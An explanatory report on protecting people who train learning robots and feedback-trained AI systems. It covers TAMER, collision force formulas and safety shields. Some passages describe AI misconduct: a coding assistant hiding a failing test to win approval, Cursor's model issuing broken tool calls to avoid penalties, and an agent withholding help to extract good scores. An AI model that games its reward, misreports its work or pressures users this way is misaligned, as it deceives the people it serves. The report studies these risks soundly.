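# Protecting people from injury and pressure while they train robots and persuasive AI systems

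## How people train AI systems while the systems act

Many AI systems learn from people who watch them work. For example, a technician supervises a robot arm that is learning to pick up cups, and takes the controls when it gets stuck. Someone else asks a chatbot a question and presses thumbs down on the answer. In both cases, software uses the person's response to change the system, which then continues to deal with people, often the same ones. This process is called online training. The system acts, receives feedback and changes in a repeating loop, so its behaviour can affect the feedback it gets later. "Online" means that updates happen as feedback arrives, not that the system uses the internet. Anyone whose scores, choices, corrections or interventions change the system is a trainer, including the chatbot user, who may not know that they are training it.

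The method lets people teach behaviour that nobody knows how to write as a formula. It also exposes them to whatever the half-trained system does next. A robot trying out a new movement can hit its supervisor, and a system that learns from approval may get it more easily by tiring or misleading people than by doing good work.

### One turn of the loop

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that arrives with general skills but still has to learn its new owners' preferences. Suppose the robot is carrying a wet mop across the living room. The state is the robot's situation, which it detects only through its cameras and sensors. An action is whatever it does next, from turning one joint to crossing the room. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each state.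 The robot wets the carpet by walking across it, and the owner gives the robot a bad mark. Software converts the mark into a number, the reward, and attaches it to the walk across the carpet. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make this action less likely in similar states. Next time, the robot may walk around the carpet or wet it in some other way, and the owner responds to the new behavior.

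In ordinary reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning these methods come from, an engineer writes the reward as a formula, without needing an owner's feedback. Such a formula can easily reward the wrong behaviour. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to hit targets along the track for points instead of heading for the finish. A person watching would have immediately given that behaviour a low score. But a person can't score every action of a robot that acts many times a second, so many systems also use a reward model, which learns to predict how a person would score a behaviour, and train on its predictions.

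The system also has to try actions whose results it doesn't yet know, which is called exploration. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes a talking robot in a public place that explores using a simple method. For each speaking option, the software keeps two counts, roughly the good and bad ratings so far. Before the robot speaks, the software uses these counts to draw a plausible success rate for each option at random, then picks the option with the highest draw. Draws for options with few ratings vary widely, so the robot sometimes tries those options. Each new rating adds one to the matching count, which slightly changes how the robot behaves with the next visitor. At worst, a visitor hears an awkward sentence, whereas a strong robot arm exploring this way makes movements that nobody has seen before.

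Much training has no such loop. A company can pay people to compare pairs of chatbot answers, store the comparisons in a file, and train on the file for as long as it likes. Direct preference optimisation, a common method for language models, works this way in its standard form. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this method uses only fixed samples from a reference model, whereas the original method of reinforcement learning from human feedback trains on samples from the model it is changing. The raters who made the file may have been bored, tired or fooled by the answers, and their mistakes stay in it, but the model being trained can't affect the raters. A frozen reward model gives similar protection. The model being trained can exploit errors in the reward model's predictions, but it can't affect raters until someone collects new ratings.

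Developers have good reasons to close the loop anyway, training a system on people's responses to its current behaviour. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that fresh data from the current model can expose ranking failures that fixed comparisons leave hidden. The coding-tool company Cursor runs one of the faster loops on live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company serves a version of its model, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with it, turns those into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the result on test suites and releases a new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so someone who complains about an edit in the morning may be working with the changed model by the afternoon. The short cycle also keeps the data "on-policy", meaning that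 people are responding to the same model that is being trained, or nearly the same one. Other loops take seconds or months, and a slow loop can still be closed.

### What people send back, and from where

Metz and colleagues sort feedback along nine dimensions. For a trainer's safety, the plainest question is what the person physically does, and where.

| Feedback | What the trainer does | Where the trainer usually is |
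|---|---|---|
| Score | Gives an action or a whole attempt a number, or a good or bad mark | At a screen, or in the room watching the robot |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two answers or two clips of behaviour | At a screen |
| Demonstration | Performs the task, by remote control or with their own body | At a control device, or beside the robot |
| Intervention | Blocks an action or takes over the controls | Near the robot, or at the wheel of a self-driving car |
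| Physical correction | Pushes the robot's arm towards where it should go | Touching the robot |
| Thumbs up or down | Marks an answer while using the product | At a screen |

People sometimes give feedback unintentionally. A robot with a camera can learn from an owner who grimaces at its cleaning or cleans the table again afterwards. Metz and colleagues point out that when feedback is optional, a user who bothers to press thumbs down probably feels strongly, so the press should count differently from an answer that the system asked for.

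Distance protects a rater from a robot's gripper but not from pressure by a system that talks. Current training settings range from robots that operators correct to chatbots tuned on user ratings. In real-robot learning of the kind that *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studies, the policy controls the robot by default, and an operator takes over when it stalls or errs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal.

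### One button press in TAMER

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") contains the whole training loop in a program small enough to follow by hand. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it so that people who can't program could train software with two keys, one for good and one for bad. H(s,a) is the score the trainer would give to action a in state s. The agent has no direct access to H, so it learns a prediction of it, Ĥ(s,a), from the key presses. Ĥ is a reward model, and the agent's policy is to take the action with the highest prediction in each state.

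In Tetris, one of Knox and Stone's two test games, an action is the final placement of a falling piece. The agent describes each possible placement by a set of numbers called features, multiplies each feature by a weight, and adds the results to get its prediction, Ĥ. In an invented example, the only two features are the number of holes a placement buries and the number of rows it adds to the tallest column, and their current weights are 0.1 and 0. Placement A buries two holes and adds one row, so its prediction is 0.2. Placement B buries none and adds one row, so its prediction is 0. The agent chooses A. The trainer sees the holes and presses the bad key, which counts as −1.

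The program compares the press with its prediction:

error = h − Ĥ(s,a) = −1 − 0.2 = −1.2

It then moves each weight by the step size (say 0.1) times the error times the feature. The weight on holes drops by 0.24, to −0.14, and the weight on height drops by 0.12, to −0.12. The prediction for A is now −0.40 and for B −0.12, so if the same choice came up again, the agent would take B. B's prediction also fell, though the trainer never judged B, because B shares a feature with A. A single press can change behaviour in many states the trainer has never seen. TAMER therefore learns quickly, but a mistaken press does more damage than one might expect.

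If the trainer presses nothing, the weights don't change. Knox and Stone didn't treat silence as a score of zero, because a silent trainer might have stopped paying attention or left, satisfied with the result.

People also respond late. In Mountain Car, the other test game, a simulated car rocks back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge a single action. So the program divides the credit for each press among recent time steps, giving each step a share equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. Knox and Stone assumed that a press refers to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The update then runs as before,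 on the credit-weighted sum of the features. If the trainer took a full second to respond, the program would credit every press to the wrong actions.

A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, usually discounted so that later ones count for less. A TAMER agent is myopic, which means that it gives later rewards no weight. It tries to maximise only the trainer's immediate response, on the assumption that a good trainer has already considered the long-term effects before pressing a key.

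TAMER also doesn't need a separate rule for exploration. When the trainer gives an action bad marks, the agent lowers its prediction for that action until another ranks highest, and then tries that one. This is convenient in Tetris, but with a robot it would mean that the trainer could discourage a dangerous movement only after the robot had made it, unless something else stopped the movement first.

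Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, and at least a quarter of the trainers for each game couldn't program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average. Some automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games to do so and learned nothing in the first hundred. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The experiments took place in simulation, with trainers at keyboards, so they provide good evidence of how fast people can teach agents but didn't test whether it is safe to stand near a robot while training it.

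### Five ways a trainer can come to harm

Injury means harm to the trainer's body, such as a bruise from a robot's swinging arm or a finger caught in a gripper. Fatigue is the loss of attention, judgement or strength caused by the work of training. That work can be extensive. *UniIntervene* (2026) says current methods for training real robots with human help depend on frequent corrections and have high labour costs.

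Pressure means making it harder or more burdensome for a trainer to stop, refuse or give a low score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging and sulking as everyday examples, and mentions "sludge", which means deliberately putting needless difficulty in the way of a choice. A robot that pleads each time the trainer reaches for the off switch applies pressure, and so does a rating form that asks for a written explanation of every low score but not of high ones.

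Manipulation means changing a trainer's feedback by exploiting their feelings, limits or false beliefs instead of by doing the task better. A coding assistant manipulates its user if it hides a failing test to get a thumbs up, but not if it correctly explains why its unfamiliar solution works, even though the explanation also raises its score. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny.

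Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery, others as bypassing reason, and many count non-coercive pressure as a form of it. A guilt trip fits the definitions of both manipulation and pressure used here, since it exploits a feeling and makes refusing unpleasant. Distinguishing the two is still useful because trainers under pressure can usually notice it and complain, which trainers with a false belief often can't do.

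Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four elements in the various definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive, in their sense of the word, if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. Training on approval or clicks can therefore produce manipulative behaviour that no designer wanted. The definition above depends only on how the feedback changed, so it applies whether or not the system intended to manipulate.

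Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Force acts on the body directly, as when someone locks a person in a room. A threat proposes to make someone worse off unless they comply. Consent given under coercion is generally invalid, though Kiener notes that not every threat is serious enough to invalidate it. Almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group can coerce. On that view, a robot that happens to pin an operator against a wall has injured or trapped them without coercing them. A manager who threatens to fire the operator for refusing another shift beside the robot is clearly coercing them. An agent that has learned to withhold help until it gets a good score is harder to classify, because it affects the user just as a threat would, even though the agent is not a person or a group.

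All five are harms to a person, or wrongs done to one. Damage to the training data is a separate problem, because it can occur without harming anyone. Cursor at first discarded any example in which its model issued an invalid tool call, a broken command to read a file or run a program. The model learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was then never penalized. The rewards no longer measured what the company cared about, though nobody had misled or worn out a user to get them. A robot can also bruise an operator's hand without affecting the accuracy of the scores in the log.

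A late correction can both signal danger to the operator and give the algorithm bad training data. For example, an operator in the third hour of a session might take over two seconds late, after the arm has already struck the table edge near their hand, and the algorithm then attaches the correction to the wrong stretch of movement. *GAINS* (2026), a method for learning from inconsistent interventions, starts from the observation that real interventions are often late, inconsistent or noisy. Software that tolerates or filters out such corrections may keep them from making the policy worse, but the operator still needs a break and more distance from the arm.

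## How a learning robot can injure the person training it

Suppose a robot needs 200 attempts to learn to pick up a cup, and a trainer puts the cup back after each one. The trainer reaches 200 times into the range of a machine whose next movement nobody has programmed. Between reaches, the trainer bends down to check whether the fingers closed properly, and sometimes takes hold of the arm to push it to the right place. Bystanders rarely come this close, because fences or caution keep them away.

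People who program ordinary industrial robots face a similar problem. The robotics chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) technical manual calls for special care for the "teacher", the worker who programs a robot with a hand-held control. The teacher can be within the robot's range while its motors have power, so a mistake can cause an injury. But the teacher chooses the robot's movements, whereas a learning robot generates some of its own.

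### Where the dangerous movement comes from

A robot can injure its trainer while it explores, trying out actions to learn from their results. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning by trial and error, without a model of its surroundings, can't avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. In a robot arm, exploration often means adding randomness to the commands. If the policy's output is to move the gripper 2 cm to the left, the software picks the actual movement at random from a range around that. This random choice doesn't account for the trainer's hand unless the robot can sense the hand and has already learned to keep clear of it, or separate software blocks the movement. Early in training, the policy's output is itself close to random.

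A policy update can also change a movement that the trainer has come to rely on. If the arm has lifted straight up after each of the last forty attempts, the trainer may now reach for the cup as soon as the gripper opens. An update meant only to improve the grasp could then make the arm swing sideways instead, because the same network weights control both the grasp and the withdrawal, just as shared features linked the two placements in Tetris.

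Ordinary robots can surprise people in a similar way. According to OSHA's manual, one program can call another that has different speeds or positions, and workers nearby may not expect the change. The manual lists over-familiarity as the most common human error, where workers get so used to a robot that they put themselves in a hazardous position. Any update to a learning robot can change the behavior they have got used to.

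A robot can also injure its trainer because its reward measures only whether it completes the task, with no penalty for hitting someone. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation with an arm that learned to take a small object from a person's open palm. When the reward counted only reaching the object, the arm pressed on the hand with more than 50 newtons, the researchers' threshold for discomfort, in 52% of runs. Adding a term for contact force cut this to 13%. A version that also discouraged jerky movement and encouraged smaller steps near the hand reduced it to 0.2%.

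These results were measured after training, so inexperience doesn't explain the first robot's roughness. The robot had learned the task as the reward defined it, and more practice would have given it no reason to be gentler. Mulkana and colleagues then tried the best policy on a real arm, with an added limit on its kinetic energy. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the measured force stayed below 10 N. That is encouraging for the finished policy, but the participants never worked with a robot that was still exploring.

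Delay can make even a good policy dangerous. The camera has to take a picture, the software has to find the trainer's hand in it, and the motors have to respond. If this takes 0.2 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 cm before it begins to react. In the 0.2 to 0.6 seconds that TAMER allows for a trainer to press a key, the same arm would travel 20 to 60 cm, so it may hit a trainer who is watching from 30 cm away, even with a finger on the stop button.

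### How hard the robot hits

Engineers estimate the force of a collision with a simple formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives it step by step. The formula treats the robot and the body part as two masses, and the flesh between them as a spring.

The robot has an effective mass m_R, which is roughly the part of its mass that takes part in the collision. The specification estimates this as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 12 kg. The body part has its own effective mass, m_H, and a stiffness, k. The robot arrives at speed v and starts to compress the spring. It slows down while the body part speeds up, until both are moving at the same speed. At that moment, the compression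 and the force are greatest. The energy of motion lost by then is

½μv², where μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

A spring pushing back with force F stores energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

F = v√(μk)

For a blow to the chest, the specification gives an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness k of 25 N per millimetre, or 25,000 N per metre. With a 12 kg robot, μ is 480/52, or about 9.2 kg, and √(μk) is about 480. The estimated force is therefore 120 N at 0.25 metres per second and 480 N at 1 metre per second. OSHA's manual gives 0.25 metres per second as the maximum speed for a robot while someone is teaching it by hand.

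Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the force limits in ISO/TS 15066. For slow, sustained contact, the chest limit is 140 N, about the weight of a 14 kg object. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force, or 280 N for the chest. The slow collision is within both limits, and the fast one exceeds both.

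In this model, the force on the chest peaks about 30 milliseconds after first touch at any speed. A robot that takes 50 milliseconds to detect contact and stop can still avoid crushing the person, but it can't soften the initial blow.

The limits are about pain, so exceeding one doesn't mean that a bone breaks. Zanella and colleagues explain that the limits come partly from a study that measured when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain at 29 places on the body, and partly from earlier German recommendations on forces with a low risk of minor injury. The specification states that the data are limited and the values may change. ISO nevertheless kept the values unchanged in its 2025 standard for installing industrial robots.

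Two of the assumptions are particularly doubtful for a robot that is still learning. The rule for effective mass ignores the arm's posture. Zanella and colleagues note that it often overestimates the mass, which errs on the safe side, but underestimates it in some postures, so the robot hits harder than the calculation predicts. An exploring robot may well get into postures that nobody has checked. The limits also assume blunt contact. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) note in *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification says to avoid sharp contact altogether, which is hard to ensure while a robot is learning to handle screwdrivers.

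### Hands trapped against a surface

A robot that hits a free hand mostly knocks it aside because the hand is light, but a hand lying on a table cannot move away. In the formula, a trapped body part counts as infinitely heavy, so μ rises to the full effective mass of the robot. The table below gives the specification's values for four body regions, with the force estimated from the formula for a 12 kg robot moving at 0.25 metres per second.

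| Body region | Limit for sustained contact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Estimated force if free to move | Estimated force if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 123 N | 237 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 120 N | 137 N |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 65 N | 173 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 52 N | 237 N |

Trapping barely changes the force on the chest, which is already heavy, but it multiplies the force on a hand by more than four. Trainers often have their hands on the table, where the objects are. A trainer who bends down to watch the gripper could be hit in the face with an estimated force of nearly twice the sustained limit, even at the slow teaching speed.

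The specification is unclear about which limit applies to a trapped hand. Kirschner and colleagues found that it first classifies contact by whether the body part can move away, but later also by how long the contact lasts. Many robots now back off when they detect a collision, so a hand can be trapped but released within half a second. Kirschner and colleagues list five ways to assess such a case. An assessor who uses the mass of a free hand gets 52 N, which looks harmless. One who treats the hand as trapped, with infinite mass, gets 237 N, which is below the 280 N limit for brief contact but above the 140 N limit for sustained contact. Zanella and colleagues recommend using infinite mass whenever a body part can't move. For a trainer's hand this seems clearly right, since the free-hand calculation ignores the table that keeps the hand from moving.

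Even that version covers only the first impact. The derivation assumes that no outside force acts during the collision, so it leaves out the force of the motors. If the robot doesn't detect the hand, its motors may keep pushing towards a target beyond the hand. The injury also gets worse the longer the pressure lasts. Kirschner and colleagues note that a sharp edge may only graze a trapped hand in a brief contact, but is likely to cut or stab it if the pressure continues.

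### Dropped loads and falling robots

A learning robot can injure its trainer while barely moving, by dropping what it holds. OSHA's manual lists gripper failure as a way for workers to be struck by flying or falling parts, but a learning robot can also drop a part when its gripper works properly, because opening the fingers is one of the actions it may try. A 2 kg object that falls one metre lands with about 20 joules of energy, while the 12 kg arm in the example above has less than 0.4 joules when moving at 0.25 metres per second. Slowing the arm therefore does little to protect a trainer whose foot is under the load.

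Cutting the power can also cause an injury. The manual warns that a hydraulic arm can drop on a worker if a line bursts and pressure is lost. Many legged robots stay upright only because their motors constantly correct their balance, so switching the motors off makes them collapse. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres releases about 400 joules. A trainer who has stepped in to steady a stumbling robot is standing where it will land, so pressing the emergency stop could bring it down on them.

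### What the accident record covers

OSHA's manual cites studies in Sweden and Japan which found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation. They happen during installation, programming, testing, repair and adjustment, when people work within the robot's reach. This fits the argument that trainers are more exposed than bystanders, since training a robot consists largely of testing and adjusting it. But the evidence is old. An earlier OSHA guideline, which refers readers to a 1986 safety standard, reports much the same finding from studies in the same two countries and calls them "recent". The manual's summary also gives no accident counts or hours of exposure, so it can't show how much more dangerous this work is.

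The manual's four example accidents show how such injuries happen. In one, a robot moved unexpectedly during programming and struck a worker, who may not have known the program or had a clear view. In another, someone accidentally switched on the power while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm hit the colleague's hand. In a third, a robot pinned a worker against a post. This appears to be the case OSHA's *Robotics* page cites from a 1984 government publication, in which the post was a steel "safety pole".

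The fourth is the closest to robot training. A service worker wiped a dirty sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could resume, and the robot struck the worker. This could easily happen in training. If the software starts a new attempt whenever the camera detects the cup back in its place, the trainer starts the robot by putting the cup down, while their hand is still next to the cup.

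More recently, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. According to the complaint, as quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, a robot in an impact test in July 2025 produced forces twenty times the threshold of pain. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. A blog post about the suit, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, adds the allegation that employees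 stood close to the robots without the required barriers or reliable emergency stops.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and has called the claims "falsehoods" that it will discredit in court. The press accounts appeared soon after the filing, before any court had tested the allegations. They don't specify which body part the pain threshold refers to, so readers can't compare the claim of twenty times that threshold with the limits in the table. They also don't specify whether the robot that hit the refrigerator was learning at the time.

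Very little data exists on injuries from robots that were learning at the time. OSHA's manual groups accidents by the work people were doing, such as programming or repair, not by whether the robot's software was changing. Nobody can calculate an injury rate for trainers from such records. Doing so would require a log of the hours people spend within reach of learning robots and of every injury and near miss, with the version of the policy that was running. Gruendel's complaint alleges that Figure had no system for tracking near misses.

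## Limits on a robot's movement and force while it learns

An engineer can protect a trainer without knowing what a learning robot will do next. Equipment separate from the robot's learned policy can cap the arm's speed, stop it when someone comes close, or limit how hard it pushes. These limits apply equally to random early movements and practised ones. The simplest come from ordinary industrial robots. Researchers have added others for learning robots, intended to keep people safe without stopping the robot so often that it learns nothing.

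### Protections that don't depend on the policy

Reduced speed gives the trainer more time to move away and softens any collision. An enabling switch, also called a hold-to-run control, lets the robot move only while the trainer holds the switch. The usual design has three positions, and the robot runs only in the middle one. It stops if the trainer lets go, or if they clench their hand as people often do when startled. An emergency stop halts the robot until someone resets it, but a person must first notice the danger and react.

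Two other protections don't rely on the trainer to react. A force limit lets the robot touch people but restricts how hard it can press. Separation monitoring tracks the distance between the person and the robot, and stops the robot before they can touch.

The main rules for such protections are in ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, Part 1 is for robot manufacturers and Part 2 is for the companies that install the robots. The revision incorporated ISO/TS 15066's requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. That specification is the source of the pain-based force limits and also set out how to calculate a minimum separation distance. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the specification will eventually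 become a standard of its own.

The 2025 text no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and refers instead to collaborative applications, as the switch maker IDEC explains. The change makes sense for robots that learn, since an arm that can safely hand over a sponge may be dangerous once it has learned to hand over a knife.

The revision also divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, describes Class 1 as very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, so their safety controls can be less reliable. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the standard includes a test of the maximum force such a robot can produce. A weak robot is probably the best choice for training where the task allows it, because its safety depends least on sensors and predictions.

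ISO 10218 doesn't cover everyone who trains a robot. It excludes places open to the public and, according to ANSI's summary of Part 1, the hazards of mobile robots. Someone teaching a mobile robot to clean their kitchen therefore has to rely mainly on ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. In June 2026, ISO had a final draft of a new edition of ISO 13482, which addresses physical contact between robots and people.

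### How much distance the trainer needs

Suppose a trainer walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot's arm moves towards the trainer at 1 metre per second. The sensors and software take 0.1 seconds to react. The arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop and travels another 0.15 metres while braking. To avoid contact before the arm has stopped, the distance between them at the start has to cover three movements:

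- the trainer's walking: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- the arm's travel before it brakes: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- the arm's travel while braking: 0.15 m

The total is 0.89 metres. The installer then adds margins for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it.

Most of this distance comes from the trainer's own walking, so a slower arm helps mainly by stopping sooner. With the same braking strength, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second stops in 0.075 seconds, and the distance falls to about 0.31 metres. But a trainer who puts a cup back in front of the gripper leaves no distance between them, so the robot has to stand still each time. That is acceptable between attempts, but a robot that also stopped during attempts whenever someone was within 0.9 metres would learn very little at a shared table.

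### Checking every few milliseconds where the person could be

A safety shield is a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any it can't show to be safe. Thumm and Althoff's *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a shield that calculates where the person could be instead of using a fixed distance. The policy chooses target joint positions for the arm every 200 milliseconds, while the shield runs every 4 milliseconds. Each check takes about half a millisecond on a laptop.

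In each cycle, the shield plans a short movement towards the policy's target, followed by a full stop. It works out the space the arm would sweep through before stopping, and all the space the person's body could occupy in that time. If the two don't overlap, the arm makes the movement. Otherwise, it carries out the stop approved in the previous cycle. Since the arm starts at rest and never moves without an approved stop available, it can always stop before the person could touch it.

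The proof assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second, that a tracking system measures all their joints within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Under the paper's braking limits, a robot joint at full speed takes a little over 0.2 seconds to stop, so the shield has to allow for the person's hand moving about 45 cm in any direction.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation. They simulated the person by replaying a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and working with a wrench, with small changes in position and timing. When the arm had to reach random targets, the unshielded version had a dangerous collision in about 20% of attempts, and the shielded version had none. Both ended up reaching the target about 65% of the time, though the unshielded version learned slightly faster.

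In a second test, the person stood in the arm's most direct path. The unshielded arm hit the person in almost every attempt during the first half of training and in about a quarter of attempts during the second half. It never learned to reach the target. The shielded arm learned to go around the person because collisions didn't cut its attempts short.

Even a perfect shield of this kind doesn't prevent all contact. In the random-target test, about 10% of the shielded attempts ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. Calling this safe is reasonable for a smooth arm, but less so for one holding a screwdriver. The person's movements were also recorded, so they couldn't change in response to the robot, whereas a real trainer might jump back or reach in to save a falling part.

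### Limiting how fast the robot may approach a danger

A control barrier function makes a robot slow down as it gets closer to a limit. An engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive when the robot's state x is safe and zero at the limit. The robot may then take only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive number. In words, h may fall, but more and more slowly as it gets close to zero.

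Suppose h is the distance between the gripper and the trainer's hand, minus 0.2 metres, and the gap may shrink no faster than αh, where α is 2 per second. When they are 0.7 metres apart, h is 0.5 metres, so the gap may shrink at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.3 metres the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.2 metres the gap may not shrink at all. If the policy's chosen action would exceed the limit, software substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. As long as the limit holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), so the gripper stays more than 0.2 metres from the hand.

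The software needs the position and speed of both the robot's arm and the trainer's hand, and a model of how the arm responds to commands. It also needs an action that satisfies the inequality, and there may not be one. If the trainer reaches towards the gripper at 1.5 metres per second when they are 0.3 metres apart, the gripper has to retreat at 1.3 metres per second. If it can't move that fast, or the table is behind it, the guarantee no longer holds.

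A barrier based on distance would have been useless in ContactRL, where the robot has to take an object from a person's palm. Mulkana and colleagues therefore limited the gripper's energy of motion:

h = E_max − ½mv²

They set E_max to 0.30 joules and m to 0.93 kg. The inequality becomes −m(v·u) + αh ≥ 0, where u is the gripper's acceleration. This limits how quickly the gripper can gain energy. In practice, the software scales down any command faster than about 0.8 metres per second.

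Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy limit also keeps the force below their 50 N discomfort threshold. That seems too strong, because the force also depends on how abruptly the hand stops the gripper. By the collision formula in ISO/TS 15066, a 0.93 kg mass moving at 0.8 metres per second would hit a free hand with about 130 N. The forces below 10 N in the real handovers therefore probably resulted more from the policy's gentle approach than from the energy limit. Participants had also been told to be cautious, and some adjusted their hands to help the robot.

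In simulation without this barrier, ContactRL had a violation rate of 0.2% and a success rate of 87.7% (87.17% in the paper's results table). A standard method that penalizes constraint violations succeeded only 56% of the time but had the same violation rate, so ContactRL was better at the task but no safer by this measure.

### Exploring only in permitted directions

A shield corrects an action after the policy has proposed it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead restricts the actions that the policy can propose. Suppose a gripper has to stay at least 20 cm from a hand on its right. When it is exactly 20 cm away, it can still move up, down or to the left. The method gives the policy a set of controls that produce only permitted movements, so even random exploration can't push the gripper into the hand.

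To do this, the researchers write each limit as c(q) ≤ 0, where q is the position of the robot's joints. In the example, c is 20 cm minus the distance to the hand. They then add an extra variable, μ, which measures how much room is left:

c(q) + ½μ² = 0

The combinations of q and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, and the robot stays within the limit as long as it moves along that surface. If d is the room left before the limit, then d = ½μ², so d changes at μ times the rate of change of μ. As μ approaches zero, the same command closes the remaining gap more slowly.

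The 2022 version replaces ½μ² with a function that leaves movement almost unrestricted when the robot is far from a limit. It also accounts for the person's measured velocity. The robot first moves to compensate for the person's approach, then explores with its remaining freedom. The method needs a model of the robot's motion and a neural network that estimates the distance to the person's body. If both are accurate, it keeps the robot within its limits from one moment to the next. Because a computer acts in steps, the robot can drift slightly off the surface, and a correction term pulls it back.

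Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot carrying a cup of water past a person at a table. The person's movements came from a recording of someone who ignored the robot. The robot had an average of 9.2 collisions over 2 million training steps. If it acted 30 times a second, as in the paper's shelf-reaching task, those steps would take about 18.5 hours, with a collision about every two hours. That rate is low for a robot learning by trial and error, but a trainer standing beside it for a working day could expect about four collisions.

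The finished policy then ran on a real robot in 25 trials, while a person looked at a phone and reached for things, ignoring the robot. There were no collisions, and the robot delivered its cup in 96% of trials. This is good evidence that the policy works outside simulation, but 25 trials are too few to show that collisions are rare. Even with a true collision rate of 11%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires perfect perception, for example from motion capture, and that training a real robot from scratch this way is still impractical.

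### Learning to dodge before learning the task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first trains a backup policy only to avoid collisions. A second policy then learns the actual task. Every tenth of a second, the task policy proposes an action, and software simulates that action followed by a few seconds of the backup policy. If the simulation ends without a collision, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy, whose next movement was already part of the last collision-free simulation.

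This works if the simulation is accurate and the software keeps finding collision-free backup movements. It can fail if the robot starts in a position where it can't avoid a collision, or if the simulation doesn't extend far enough into the future. It can also fail because people are unpredictable. In one simulated environment, a person moves their hands to random points and ignores the robot. The table gives the average time until a collision there. In every row except the last, the task policy's actions were random.

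| Protection | Average time until a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 seconds |
| Braking to a stop as the backup movement | 32 seconds |
| Dodging, simulated 2 seconds ahead, with the hand's target unknown | 72 seconds |
| Dodging, simulated 2 seconds ahead, with the hand's target known | More than 2,000 seconds |
| Dodging all the time, with no task | More than 40,000 seconds |

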